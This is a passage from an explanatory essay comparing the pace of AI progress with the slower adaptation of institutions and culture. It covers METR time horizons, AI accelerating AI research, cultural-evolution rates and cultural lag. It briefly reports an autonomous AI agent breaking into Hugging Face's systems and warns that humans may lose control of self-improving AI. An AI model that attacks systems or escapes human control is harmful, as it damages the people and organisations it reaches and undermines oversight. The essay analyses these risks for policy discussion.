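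People can often reverse the harm an AI system causes if its designers plan ahead. Designers can make an AI agent's actions reversible and give it access only to what it needs for its task. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. American regulators expanded these rules after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. But nobody can reverse a death or recall a model's weights after they are published.

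A licensed taxi company that uses AI to drive its cars meets the conditions fairly well, except in fatal crashes, but an anonymous criminal running a downloaded model on a private computer meets hardly any of them.

### Institutional inertia

The economist Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, takes a position between the optimists and the pessimists. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, he argues that growth always depends on both technology and institutions. He is not worried that innovation will run out, because AI can help produce new ideas as well as goods and services. He sees the main danger as governments, regulators and schools adapting too slowly.

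Aghion estimates that AI could add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, compared with 0.8 for information technology and 1.3 for electricity. After ten years, productivity would be about 7% higher than without AI. That is a large gain, but far less than the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely. Aghion extrapolates from earlier technologies, so his estimate can't show whether AI will follow the same pattern.

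Aghion's warning is based on the information technology boom of the 1990s. A few companies, such as Google, Amazon and Walmart, used the technology to grow so dominant that they discouraged new competitors. After 2000, Americans started new companies at a much lower rate, and productivity growth slowed even though the technology kept improving. To prevent a repeat, Aghion wants stronger competition policy, public investment in computing power and better education. He also praises Denmark, where people who lose their jobs can receive up to 90% of their pay for two years while they retrain.

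Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow institutions to protect people, whereas Aghion fears the losses that slowness will cause. Both can be right, because adopting AI slowly is different from changing the rules slowly. A hospital protects its patients by waiting for proof before it uses a diagnostic tool, but nobody is safer if the government takes ten years to decide who is liable for the tool's mistakes. The same habits often cause both kinds of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

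Their later writing is closer to Aghion's view. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability, but say they "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If slow clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine, for example, they think the next question is how to speed up trials without making them less safe. Slow adoption is also a poor reason to postpone laws against existing harms. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present problems such as deepfakes and misinformation.

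Some countries may adapt much better than others. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) compares AI to the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people and made labour scarce. Workers in western Europe gained power and feudalism weakened, while lords in eastern Europe held wages down and serfdom grew stronger. The example comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who use it to show how a shock can magnify small differences between institutions. Nagar and Eaves expect countries to diverge more if AI improves quickly and remains concentrated in a few places. Britain has already built an institute to test advanced AI, while 2.2 billion people still lack internet access.

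### Competitive pressure to give up control

An institution's power to refuse AI protects people only while the institution is willing to use it. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken that willingness, as do Kulveit and colleagues.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut safety are an old problem with a known solution. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies competed by neglecting safety, because most of the harm fell on workers and customers. Once regulation made companies pay for the harm, they no longer gained by being careless. Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to race to adopt AI carelessly, since most of the accidents would happen at home. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but they did not race in the same way to build nuclear power plants, and fear of accidents held the industry back in many places.

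This reply excludes military AI, where the pressure to act faster than an opponent is probably greatest. It also deals mainly with accidents. If every company replaced its managers with safe, reliable AI, regulators would have nothing to punish, but people could still lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. *AI is not normal technology* also objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a gradual start does not show that AI will remain like earlier technologies. In contrast, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even human-level AI would not make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible.

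### Progress inside laboratories

AI companies can use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals, banks or governments to adopt it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the leading American labs' effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years, the vast majority of them AI systems. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) expects AI to automate AI research from end to end and is "not sure society is ready". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can build their own successors.

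In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes this possibility seriously but says no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work, because the later stages would still take time. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes faster progress in models from faster change in society. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is improving itself but doubts that this will lead to a sudden takeoff.

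There is also some evidence that AI can't yet do a researcher's whole job. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team acknowledges that AI has improved rapidly at tasks with easily checked results, and plans to repeat the experiment with newer systems. The result applies to the agents they tested and is little guide to how long this limitation will last.

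Defenders of this view concede the most on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it, and Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some such break with the past. Their argument about adoption is a good reason to doubt that the economy would change overnight. It gives less reason to doubt that an AI system could cause harm from inside the laboratory, because the laboratory is already using it. Outside institutions could control that risk only if they could see what was happening there and had the power to stop it.

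### Harms that need nobody's consent

A hospital that decides not to buy an AI system can still be attacked by one. In July 2026, Underhill reported in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) finds the case for slow economic change persuasive, but thinks the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons make AI abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action.

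In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker can bypass the slow process of organisational adoption. But they think restricting access to powerful models would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software, paid people to report flaws and released fixes faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Governments can guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, whether or not an attacker uses AI.

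Defenders also have some lasting advantages, since they can use the same AI tools as attackers and they know their own systems better. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change to internet security was not painless, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI.

But resilience is a form of institutional adaptation, so this reply assumes that institutions can act in time. The US government would have to pass laws, provide money and coordinate many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened its ability to do so. The few months that restrictions might gain could therefore be more valuable than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, especially to a hospital that needs longer than that to replace its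 old software.

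## How fast culture changes compared with genes

Replacing a hospital's software and rewriting a law are both cultural changes. Several researchers have tried to measure how much faster culture changes than genes, but they studied arrowheads, pots and pop songs rather than governments.

### Why culture can outrun genes

People inherit genes only from their parents, but they can learn a useful idea from anyone, so a new idea can spread through a population in months. People can also improve an idea on purpose before they pass it on, whereas genetic mutations arise at random. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, gives these reasons for expecting culture to change faster than genes, but notes that nobody had compared the two systematically.

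Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, make a similar argument using the breeder's equation, a formula for how much a trait changes when some individuals leave more copies than others. Divided by the length of a generation, it reads

ΔZ = *h*²*S* / *G*.

Here ΔZ is the change in the trait per year, *h*² is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from inheritance, *S* is how far the individuals who get copied differ from the average, and *G* is the length of a generation in years. A human generation lasts about 20 years. A cultural generation is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. All else being equal, a skill that people passed on after a year would change 20 times as fast as a human gene. Waring and Wood think *S* is often larger for culture too, because learners can choose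 to copy the most successful people they know.

Learning from many people also makes a society more inventive. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions come from networks of people who share ideas, which they call "collective brains", not from lone geniuses. Members of these networks combine existing ideas, make small improvements and notice lucky accidents. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some accidentally touched a hot stove, but he recognised the value of the result only because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems.

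Muthukrishna and Henrich explain why the size of the network matters with a model that Henrich published in 2004. Everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most people fall short, but a few do better, and the best of them becomes the example for the next generation. If *N* people try, fall short by α on average, and get results whose spread is β, then the group's highest level of skill changes each generation by about

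β ln *N* − α.

If α is 5 and β is 1, the group needs about 148 learners (*e*⁵) to stop its best skill from declining. If better teaching reduces α to 4, about 55 learners (*e*⁴) are enough. More variety that raises β to 1.25, with α still at 5, also reduces the number to 55.

Some evidence supports this model. Islands in Oceania with more people and more outside contact had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. This could partly be because good tools let an island feed more people. But laboratory experiments also support the model, and in those the researchers decided how many people each participant could learn from. When the task was hard enough, groups with more examples to copy became more skilled over successive "generations" of participants.

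Institutions affect how well a collective brain works. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by encouraging some ways of reasoning and suppressing others. Scientific journals, for example, help researchers find one another's mistakes.

### What slows culture down

Culture can also stay the same for a long time. Perreault gives the example of hunter-gatherers in northern Asia, who used tools made from tiny stone blades for more than 3,000 years. Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

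Norms can be slow to change, partly because people tend to do what most others around them do. Groups also punish members who break their norms, and people often keep a custom to show which group they belong to. Muthukrishna and Henrich add that societies "harden" some norms by writing them into legal codes and constitutions, which makes those norms more reliable but also harder to change when conditions change.

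Many institutions are also slow to change because nobody can change them alone. A person can buy a new phone without asking anyone, but switching to the other side of the road only works if all drivers do it together.

Societies also differ in how much deviation they tolerate. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a comparison of 68 countries in which countries with more varied values and beliefs were more innovative. Societies with strict norms tend to produce small improvements instead of radical inventions. The 68-country result is only a correlation, and wealth or education could partly explain it.

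*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* points out that people can build up good solutions by copying what works, even without understanding why. But this kind of learning depends on some people trying things that fail. It suits problems that a society can survive getting wrong many times, such as how to make a better pot, far better than it suits irreversible harms.

### Arrowheads and finches

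Perreault collected 573 rates of cultural change from archaeological studies, most of them about North America. The rates are for traits such as arrowhead length, pot thickness and pit house depth. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals.

He expressed both kinds of rate in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) per million years, so the rate is

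*d* = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes of the trait at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. If the average arrowhead in a region grew from 40 to 44 millimetres in a century, it changed at a rate of about 953 darwins. Because the formula uses logarithms, it measures proportional change, and a longhouse that grew by 10% in a century would have the same rate.

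The cultural rates averaged 4,709 darwins and the biological rates 3,187, but these averages are misleading because measured rates depend heavily on the time between measurements. A finch's beak may get larger in a dry year and smaller in a wet one. Yearly measurements will show two rapid changes, but measurements taken a decade apart may show almost none. Many traits also stop changing once they reach a size that works, so the calculated rate falls as the interval gets longer.

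Perreault found the same pattern in culture. It partly explains why recent culture seems to change so much faster than ancient culture, since archaeologists usually have to measure older changes over longer intervals. To compare like with like, he fitted a line to each set of rates and read off the typical rate for a given interval:

| Time between measurements | Typical rate for technologies | Typical rate for animals | Change in technologies | Change in animals |
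|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins | 76,104 darwins | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 21,989 darwins | 14,707 darwins | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins | 61 darwins | 42% | 6% |

Culture and animals change equally fast over a month, but culture changes about 1.5 times as fast over a year and nearly six times as fast over 1,000 years. Perreault suggests that some of culture's advantage appears only in the long run, though he warns that some of the rapid changes in animals may not be genetic. An animal's body can respond to its surroundings, for example by growing larger when food is plentiful.

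Culture's lead over genes, measured over a year, is surprisingly small given Hawking's estimate that useful information accumulates millions of times faster in writing than in DNA. Hawking counted how much people add to libraries, whereas Perreault measured how much familiar objects change.

Perreault's figures probably understate the difference for humans. When an object changes very quickly, archaeologists often can't tell whether people changed their habits or a different population moved in, so the fastest changes tend to be missing from the record. Many of the animals also reproduce much faster than people, so Perreault recalculated the rates per generation, leaving out the fossils and assuming a human generation of 20 years. By this measure, culture changed faster than biology over every interval.

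### Pop songs and moths

In 2020, Lambert, Leroi and colleagues reported that much of modern culture changes no faster than some animals do. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists what they studied:

- 17,094 songs from the American charts (1960–2010)
- 2,210 car models from the American market (1950–2010)
- 2,203 novels from the United States, Ireland and England (1840–1890)
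- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* (1960–2008)

They tracked traits such as loud guitars in the songs, engine power in the cars and the theme of "grief and sorrow" in the novels. They then compared how fast these traits changed with how fast animals such as Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth evolved. Biologists had studied these species for decades in the hope of seeing evolution happen, so the species probably evolve about as fast as animals can.

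Leroi, an evolutionary biologist, thinks culture seems to change faster than it does because we notice short-term changes that later cancel out. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few years later and returns to the charts. Listeners like some novelty but not too much, which keeps musicians close to what is familiar.

Perreault replied in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the animals had generations of about a year. He thought the useful question was how fast moths and snails would evolve if they lived as long as people. Leroi answered that pop songs also have generations of about a year, because musicians take about that long to write and release a song inspired by another. But he agreed that even the slowest-changing cultural objects changed faster than human biology.

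Perreault's comparison is the better test of Hawking's claim, which was about human genes. The 2020 study is still a useful warning against confusing activity with change. A parliament can pass hundreds of laws a year and work much as it did 50 years earlier.

The study also left out computers and mobile phones because the researchers had no suitable data. Leroi expects that computers evolve very fast.

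### Is culture replacing genes?

Waring and Wood proposed in *BioScience* in 2025 that culture changes faster than genes and is replacing them as the main way humans adapt. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives the example of poor eyesight. Natural selection might once have made it rarer over many generations, but now people can wear glasses. Similarly, caesarean sections save mothers and babies whom difficult births would once have killed.

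The theory also predicts that groups will become more important than individuals. Nobody can run a hospital or a sewage system alone, so people's survival depends more and more on the society they belong to. Waring and Wood compare this to the stage in evolution when single cells began to form animals and plants. They suggest that human societies might, in the far future, become "superorganisms" that evolve mainly through culture.

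So far this is a proposal with supporting examples. Waring and Wood suggest two measures of the transition, each from zero to one. The first is the share of inherited differences between people that comes from culture rather than genes. The second is the share of differences in people's survival and reproduction that depends on which group they belong to. They haven't calculated either number for humanity. Their estimate that our species has recently entered the last of three stages is their own judgement, and they concede that it may be impossible to separate the effects of genes and culture on a trait such as cooperation.

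Their evidence comes from other people's research, much of which *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) had already reviewed. When the university announced the theory, the team was still developing its models and planning to collect data. Even if the theory is right, it describes a change over thousands of years, so we can't use it to judge whether a government could respond to a new AI system in six months.

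### AI progress in darwins

We can also express AI progress in darwins, using the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Suppose it doubles every 3.6 months, a figure from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It then doubles 3.33 times a year and grows about tenfold (2^3.33 ≈ 10.1). The natural logarithm of 10.1 is about 2.31, and a year is one millionth of a million years, so the rate is

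2.31 / 0.000001 = 2.31 million darwins.

The computers Hawking described, which doubled in speed every 18 months, changed at about 460,000 darwins. That is about 100 times Perreault's typical cultural rate over one year, and nearly four times the fastest rate in his data, the rate for iron and steel arrowheads in Saskatchewan.

The traits behind these numbers are not truly comparable. Arrowheads have a size that works best, and one ten times as wide would be useless, while AI developers want the time horizon to be as long as possible. Other measures of performance can also rise very quickly. If a transatlantic message took ten days by ship and ten minutes by telegraph, and the cable opened within a year, the speed of communication changed at over seven million darwins.

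The result also depends on how we measure a trait. If each side of a square grows by 10%, its area grows by 21%, and the rate in darwins is twice as high for the area as for the side. Perreault avoided this by using only one-dimensional measurements, such as length and thickness. Nobody knows what a one-dimensional measurement of AI capability would be.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as those that took half an hour, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps add the same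 number of darwins.

None of these studies measures institutions. Perreault says it is unclear whether his findings apply to them, or to social norms or modern information technology. Darwins would also be a poor unit for institutions. A law may stay the same for 30 years and then change overnight, so its average rate of change is of little use. A more useful measure is how long people waited for the change after they needed it.

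### Cultural lag

AI is a product of culture, because people learn how to build it from one another. As long as people direct the research, a society's struggle to control AI is a case of one part of its culture changing faster than another, not of a slow species competing with a fast machine.

The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn described this problem in 1922 and called it "cultural lag". An invention changes people's material conditions, but their laws and customs, which suited the old conditions, take longer to adjust. In the meantime, people suffer from the mismatch.

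Ogburn's main example was workplace accidents. In a small workshop, where accidents were rare, it was reasonable to expect an injured worker to sue whoever was at fault. Factories and railways made accidents common, but employers could often avoid paying by showing that a fellow worker had been careless, or that the victim had accepted the risk by taking the job. Compensation laws later made payment almost automatic. Ogburn estimated that industrial accidents killed about 3,500 American men a year in 1870, yet no state had a lasting compensation law in force before 1910. At the accident rates of his own time, about 300,000 men would have died in those 40 years.

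Once a few states had acted, the others quickly followed, and by January 1922 all but six of the 48 had such a law. Germany had passed one in the 1880s, a generation before the United States, although the two countries used much the same kinds of machines. Human biology can't explain that difference, so politics and law must have caused at least part of the delay.

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that the idea of cultural lag was popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, although critics attacked it as subjective. The criticism had some merit. Ogburn had no accident statistics for 1870, so he estimated deaths by applying a later accident rate to census figures, then judged that the number justified a law. Someone who thought the need became clear in 1890 would find a lag half as long. Calling the law late also assumes that people needed it.

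Ogburn thought laws could sometimes keep up with technology if people prepared for an invention before it arrived, but that this would take an unusual amount of planning and foresight.

### Fast change in the wrong direction

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that modern culture changes quickly but often for the worse. In his view, cultural evolution works only if there are many cultures and the ones that function badly disappear. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed many of those that went wrong. Most cultures have since merged into one global culture led by an elite. Peace and wealth let bad customs survive, while activists keep pushing for new, untested ones.

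Hanson makes an exception for technology and business, where one person or company can try something new and others can copy it if it works. He worries about norms and laws that nobody can change alone, and suspects that falling birth rates and overcomplicated legal systems are signs of decline. If he is right, some institutions are moving away from what their societies need, and making them change faster would do more harm than good.

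There are good reasons to doubt this. Waring and Wood point out that one culture can replace another without conquest or deaths, because people can adopt new customs. American states, for example, copied one another's compensation laws without any state having to collapse first. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that too much contact can reduce variety, but they think human societies are still so loosely connected that more contact would probably help. This is a weaker objection to Hanson, because they write mainly about innovation, which he doesn't dispute.

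Hanson also calls a culture maladaptive if it eventually dies out, even if its members live well. People who choose to have fewer children may shrink their culture without making their institutions any worse at preventing accidents or controlling technology.

Hanson responds to the point about copying by arguing that people imitate whoever has high status, and that what brings status can itself change for the worse. This is more convincing for customs whose effects are hard to see than for laws whose results, such as deaths at work, are easy to count. Some of AI's effects, such as car crashes, are easy to count, but its influence on what people believe is not. Hanson's concern about variety also applies to AI policy. If every country adopted the same rules, it would be hard to tell whether different ones would have worked better. Countries that tried different rules could learn from one another's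 mistakes, as long as those mistakes stayed within their borders and could be corrected.

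## How fast AI capabilities grow and spread

The time countries have to learn from such mistakes depends on how quickly AI systems improve and how quickly people start using them. The best-known measure of improvement is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### Measuring a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. They gave skilled people a range of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. AI systems then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a curve for each system that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person needs. We can write the curve as

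P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 1, it should complete 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of tasks that take them four hours. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which in this example would be 15 minutes.

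A five-hour horizon means that an AI system has about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts five hours, though the system may finish them much sooner. The tasks come mainly from software and AI research, so the result doesn't mean that the system can do half of what a lawyer or a nurse does in five hours.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. Over the whole period the doubling time was still 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but it was much shorter for recent models. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues, also at METR, put it at about 3.6 months. These differences become very large over the few years that a major law can take:

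| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | about 330 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 5,000 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | about 1,000 times |

The last column assumes that each trend continues for three years, which is uncertain. The November figure doesn't show that progress sped up again during 2026, since METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was even shorter.

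Part of the apparent acceleration comes from changes to the test. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's older set of tasks and 131 days on the new set. On the new tasks, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

METR has also been running out of tasks that are hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra (2026) didn't take the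 12 hours literally, but still concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast had been much too conservative.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data at the end of November, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR had timed people who were unusually fast or slow. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

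This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow. Such an error also has little effect on forecasts. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error changes the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a more serious problem, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true doubling time would be different.

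Fithian showed that some tenfold increases in the horizon are much easier to achieve than others, so a steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress.

### Work that needs judgment

A computer can check the results of most of METR's tasks, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers can train models on tasks like these with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. This training is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm.

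METR's November update included some of these harder tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects that establishing a trend for this kind of work will remain difficult.

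Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern. Progress had accelerated on three of its measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on another measure, which tests models without external tools, though it had too little early data to be confident.

This unevenness is bad for institutions because much of their work requires judgment. A model that is excellent at writing code helps an AI developer more than it helps a regulator who must decide whether the evidence of harm is strong enough to act on. If the pattern lasts, AI will speed up its own development before it speeds up the work of the people responsible for controlling it.

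### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its November newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points more than the previous record-holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken a little over four months.

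The index is better at showing which model is ahead than how far ahead it is. A point has no meaning outside the scale, so nobody can say whether the step from 160 to 174 is as large as the step from 146 to 160. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

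### Inside Anthropic

The most capable models are often unreleased, so people who study only public models see progress late. In 2026 METR got inside access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

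METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

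METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic is already in an early stage of the process Hawking described, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, although people are still directing it. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release, and thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. METR (2026) reports this in a summary that Anthropic had the chance to edit.

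Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted material.

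Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's finding but regrets that the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Mowshowitz also points out that the estimate depends on Anthropic's internal models, because the public models alone also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

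METR also assessed the models that Anthropic had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. It published this assessment on November 5, almost four months later. METR estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubles in about that time, so even evaluators with unusual access can be one doubling behind by the time they inform the public.

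### Benchmarks and real work

OpenAI has been more open about how well AI does the company's research. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much as such figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

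A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported in November how often the company's agents completed tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam used scores on the Epoch index to estimate the 80% time horizon that METR's tests would give the companies' models. These estimates were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The best model of September 1 would have had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which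 is 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

The twelve-minute figure and the finding that agents complete almost half of all tasks lasting two to four hours can both be true, because they use different success rates. An agent can succeed at half of its long tasks and still fail at more than a fifth of its short ones if many failures have causes that have little to do with length, such as unclear instructions or missing access to a file. Naam's comparison therefore mainly shows that AI is unreliable at real work. It is weaker evidence of how difficult a task AI can sometimes complete.

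Naam believes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. This is a good explanation for at least part of the gap, but there could be other causes. Researchers may give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible for anyone. They also tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which keeps the success rate down. Naam's figures don't cover Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data and may be ahead.

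Naam also finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict. But four months is a short period for judging a trend, and the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

How much reliability matters depends on the user. A system that succeeds 5% of the time is too unreliable for a hospital but might be enough for an attacker. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

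### How quickly people and companies adopt AI

More than a billion people use AI, and new products can spread quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

Customers' spending on AI has also grown quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The acceleration is partly due to Anthropic's increasing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if each company had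 kept growing at the same rate.

Customers who spend more on AI don't necessarily get proportionately more done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 software developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the company didn't have to undo a larger share of them. But a code change is only a step towards a product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

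Amdahl's law gives a possible explanation. Suppose that the same team does all the work on a release and that AI makes the coding 2.8 times faster, which is what a 180% increase means. Releases will then rise by 30% if coding originally took up about 36% of the team's time:

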